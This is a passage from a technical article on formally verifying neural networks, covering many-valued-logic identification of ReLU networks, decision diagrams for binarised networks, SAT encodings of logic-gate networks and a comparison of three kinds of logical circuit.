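for every x, although the left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one. No rule that changes a single layer at a time can turn one into the other.

In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) prove that if two ReLU networks with integer weights and biases compute the same function from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1], a formula for one can be turned into a formula for the other in a finite number of steps, each using one axiom of Łukasiewicz logic. The proof relies on Chang's completeness theorem, by which the axioms can transform any formula into any other with the same values. They also extend the result to rational and real weights.

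One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers whose formula is (¬x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (x ⊙ y). Moving the brackets gives

(¬x ⊙ (¬x ⊙ x)) ⊙ y

The axioms include ¬x ⊙ x = 0 and 0 ⊙ y = 0 for any y. The whole formula therefore equals 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

This could help someone who has replaced a network with a smaller one and wants to prove that the two compute the same function. The proof is a list of rewrites, which a simple program can check because each step only replaces one piece of text with another according to an axiom. Checking it requires no linear programs or rounding.

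Finding the rewrites is harder. Checking whether a network is zero everywhere is already coNP-hard, as the 3-SAT construction with the output min(0, N) shows. Rewriting proofs therefore can't all be short unless NP equals coNP, and the same is true of the solvers' proofs. If the networks differ, no series of rewrites exists, so a search for one could go on forever. An ordinary complete verifier can handle both cases by checking whether N1 − N2 and N2 − N1 are never negative. If the networks differ, it returns an input on which they disagree.

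A compressed network usually computes a slightly different function, so exact equality may be too strict. The logic can express a tolerance as well. Let A and B be formulas for the two networks. The formula A ↔ B, which is the minimum of A → B and B → A, has the value 1 − |A − B|. In Rational Pavelka logic, the formula

0.99 → (A ↔ B)

is valid exactly when the two outputs never differ by more than 0.01.

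### Binarised networks

In a binarised network, every weight is −1 or 1 and every hidden neuron outputs one of two values. If each input also takes one of two values, the network computes a Boolean function.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs a, b and c, each −1 or 1, and outputs 1 when a − b + c ≥ 1. The sum consists of three terms that are each −1 or 1, so it is at least 1 exactly when two or more of them are 1. Reading 1 as true and −1 as false, the neuron computes

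(a AND NOT b) OR (a AND c) OR (NOT b AND c)

Writing out all the combinations this way would take too long for a neuron with 100 inputs. A decision diagram is much shorter because it reads the inputs one at a time and tracks only how many terms have been 1 so far. After i inputs there are i + 1 possible counts, so a neuron with n inputs needs at most (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 nodes, or 5,151 for n = 100.

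Such a diagram is a tractable circuit, meaning that some questions that are hard to answer for circuits in general can be answered in time proportional to its size. Working backwards from the end, we can count how many input combinations make the neuron output 1, which is four out of eight for the neuron above. A similar pass finds the smallest number of individual inputs that must change to reverse the output, which measures robustness.

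It is difficult to get one diagram for a whole network because later neurons depend on every neuron in the first layer, so the diagram may have to track several counts at once. With 100 inputs and ten neurons in the first layer, there are up to 101¹⁰ combinations of counts, or about 10²⁰. Many may never occur, and some may lead to the same final output, so the diagram can be much smaller.

But no method can always find a small diagram quickly unless P = NP. If weights may also be 0, a neuron can represent a 3-SAT clause by testing whether at least one of three statements is true. An output neuron can then test whether all the clause neurons are on. So verification is coNP-complete even for a binarised network with one hidden layer.

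### Logic-gate networks

A logic-gate network replaces neurons with two-input logic gates. Training chooses each gate's function from the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, which include AND, OR and exclusive or.

Gradient-based training doesn't work directly on gates because their outputs jump between 0 and 1. During training, each gate instead computes a weighted average of all 16 functions, extended to values between 0 and 1. For example, AND becomes ab, and OR becomes a + b − ab. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight. Discarding the other functions can change the network's outputs, so a verifier has to work on the final gates rather than the averages.

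Final gates are easy to pass to a SAT solver. For a gate c = a AND b, three clauses are enough:

- NOT c OR a
- NOT c OR b
- c OR NOT a OR NOT b

Each gate needs at most four clauses, so the encoding grows linearly with the number of gates. The solver can also detect conflicts by logic alone, without the linear programs or bounds that make clause learning slow for ReLU networks. The search can still take exponential time in the worst case.

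Such a network can classify inputs by assigning each class a group of output gates and choosing the class with the most gates on. A robustness query then needs an additional circuit to count the gates that are on in each group and compare the totals.

The binary encoding of the input also has to represent small changes correctly. A pixel in a digital photograph usually has 256 brightness levels, which fit into 8 bits. But going from level 127 to level 128 changes 01111111 to 10000000, so the smallest change in brightness flips all eight bits. One remedy is to use 255 bits per pixel, where each bit indicates whether the brightness has reached a certain level. A change of one level then flips only one bit, but the network needs 255 inputs per pixel instead of 8.

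A property proved quickly for a Boolean network may not hold for a ReLU network trained on the same data, because the two compute different functions. A fair comparison of verification times would also have to include each network's accuracy and the number of inputs it classifies robustly.

### Three kinds of logical circuit

The phrase "logical circuit" can therefore mean three things, which the five-neuron network illustrates. In the Boolean version, x takes only the values −2, −1, 0 and 1, stored in two bits p and q as 10, 11, 00 and 01. N is negative only at −2, so the circuit needs just one OR gate and one NOT gate.

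| Kind of circuit | For the five-neuron network | Inputs covered | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear tests joined by AND and OR | [x + 1 ≥ 0] AND [1 − x ≥ 0] | every real x | the sign of N |
| many-valued formula | (u ⊕ u ⊕ u ⊕ u) ∧ (¬u ⊕ ¬u ⊕ ¬u ⊕ ¬u) | −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | N + 1, clipped to between 0 and 1 |
| Boolean circuit | NOT p OR q | −2, −1, 0 and 1 | the sign of N |

A circuit of linear tests suits the standard query on a continuous set, such as all positions and speeds of a vehicle within certain limits. A many-valued formula can also express that query, and it suits questions about the output's value or whether two networks agree.

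The Boolean circuit can't be used to check the property over the interval [−1.5, 1], because it has no input for −1.5, where N is −0.5. A proof that covers only −1, 0 and 1 would miss this violation. This limitation doesn't apply to a network whose actual inputs are discrete, such as digital images, and for such a network the circuit can also be used to count things such as the inputs that violate a property. In this example, one of the four inputs does.

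Boolean circuits could also help with the floating-point gap, since a computer stores every input, weight and output as bits. Heiman and colleagues trace Boolean descriptions of neural networks back to McCulloch and Pitts, who studied neurons that are either on or off. They also cite recent work that describes networks with floating-point numbers in a Boolean logic. If the order of operations is fixed, such a circuit represents the deployed network, including its rounding. But multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes thousands of gates, and a network with a million weights performs at least a million such multiplications.
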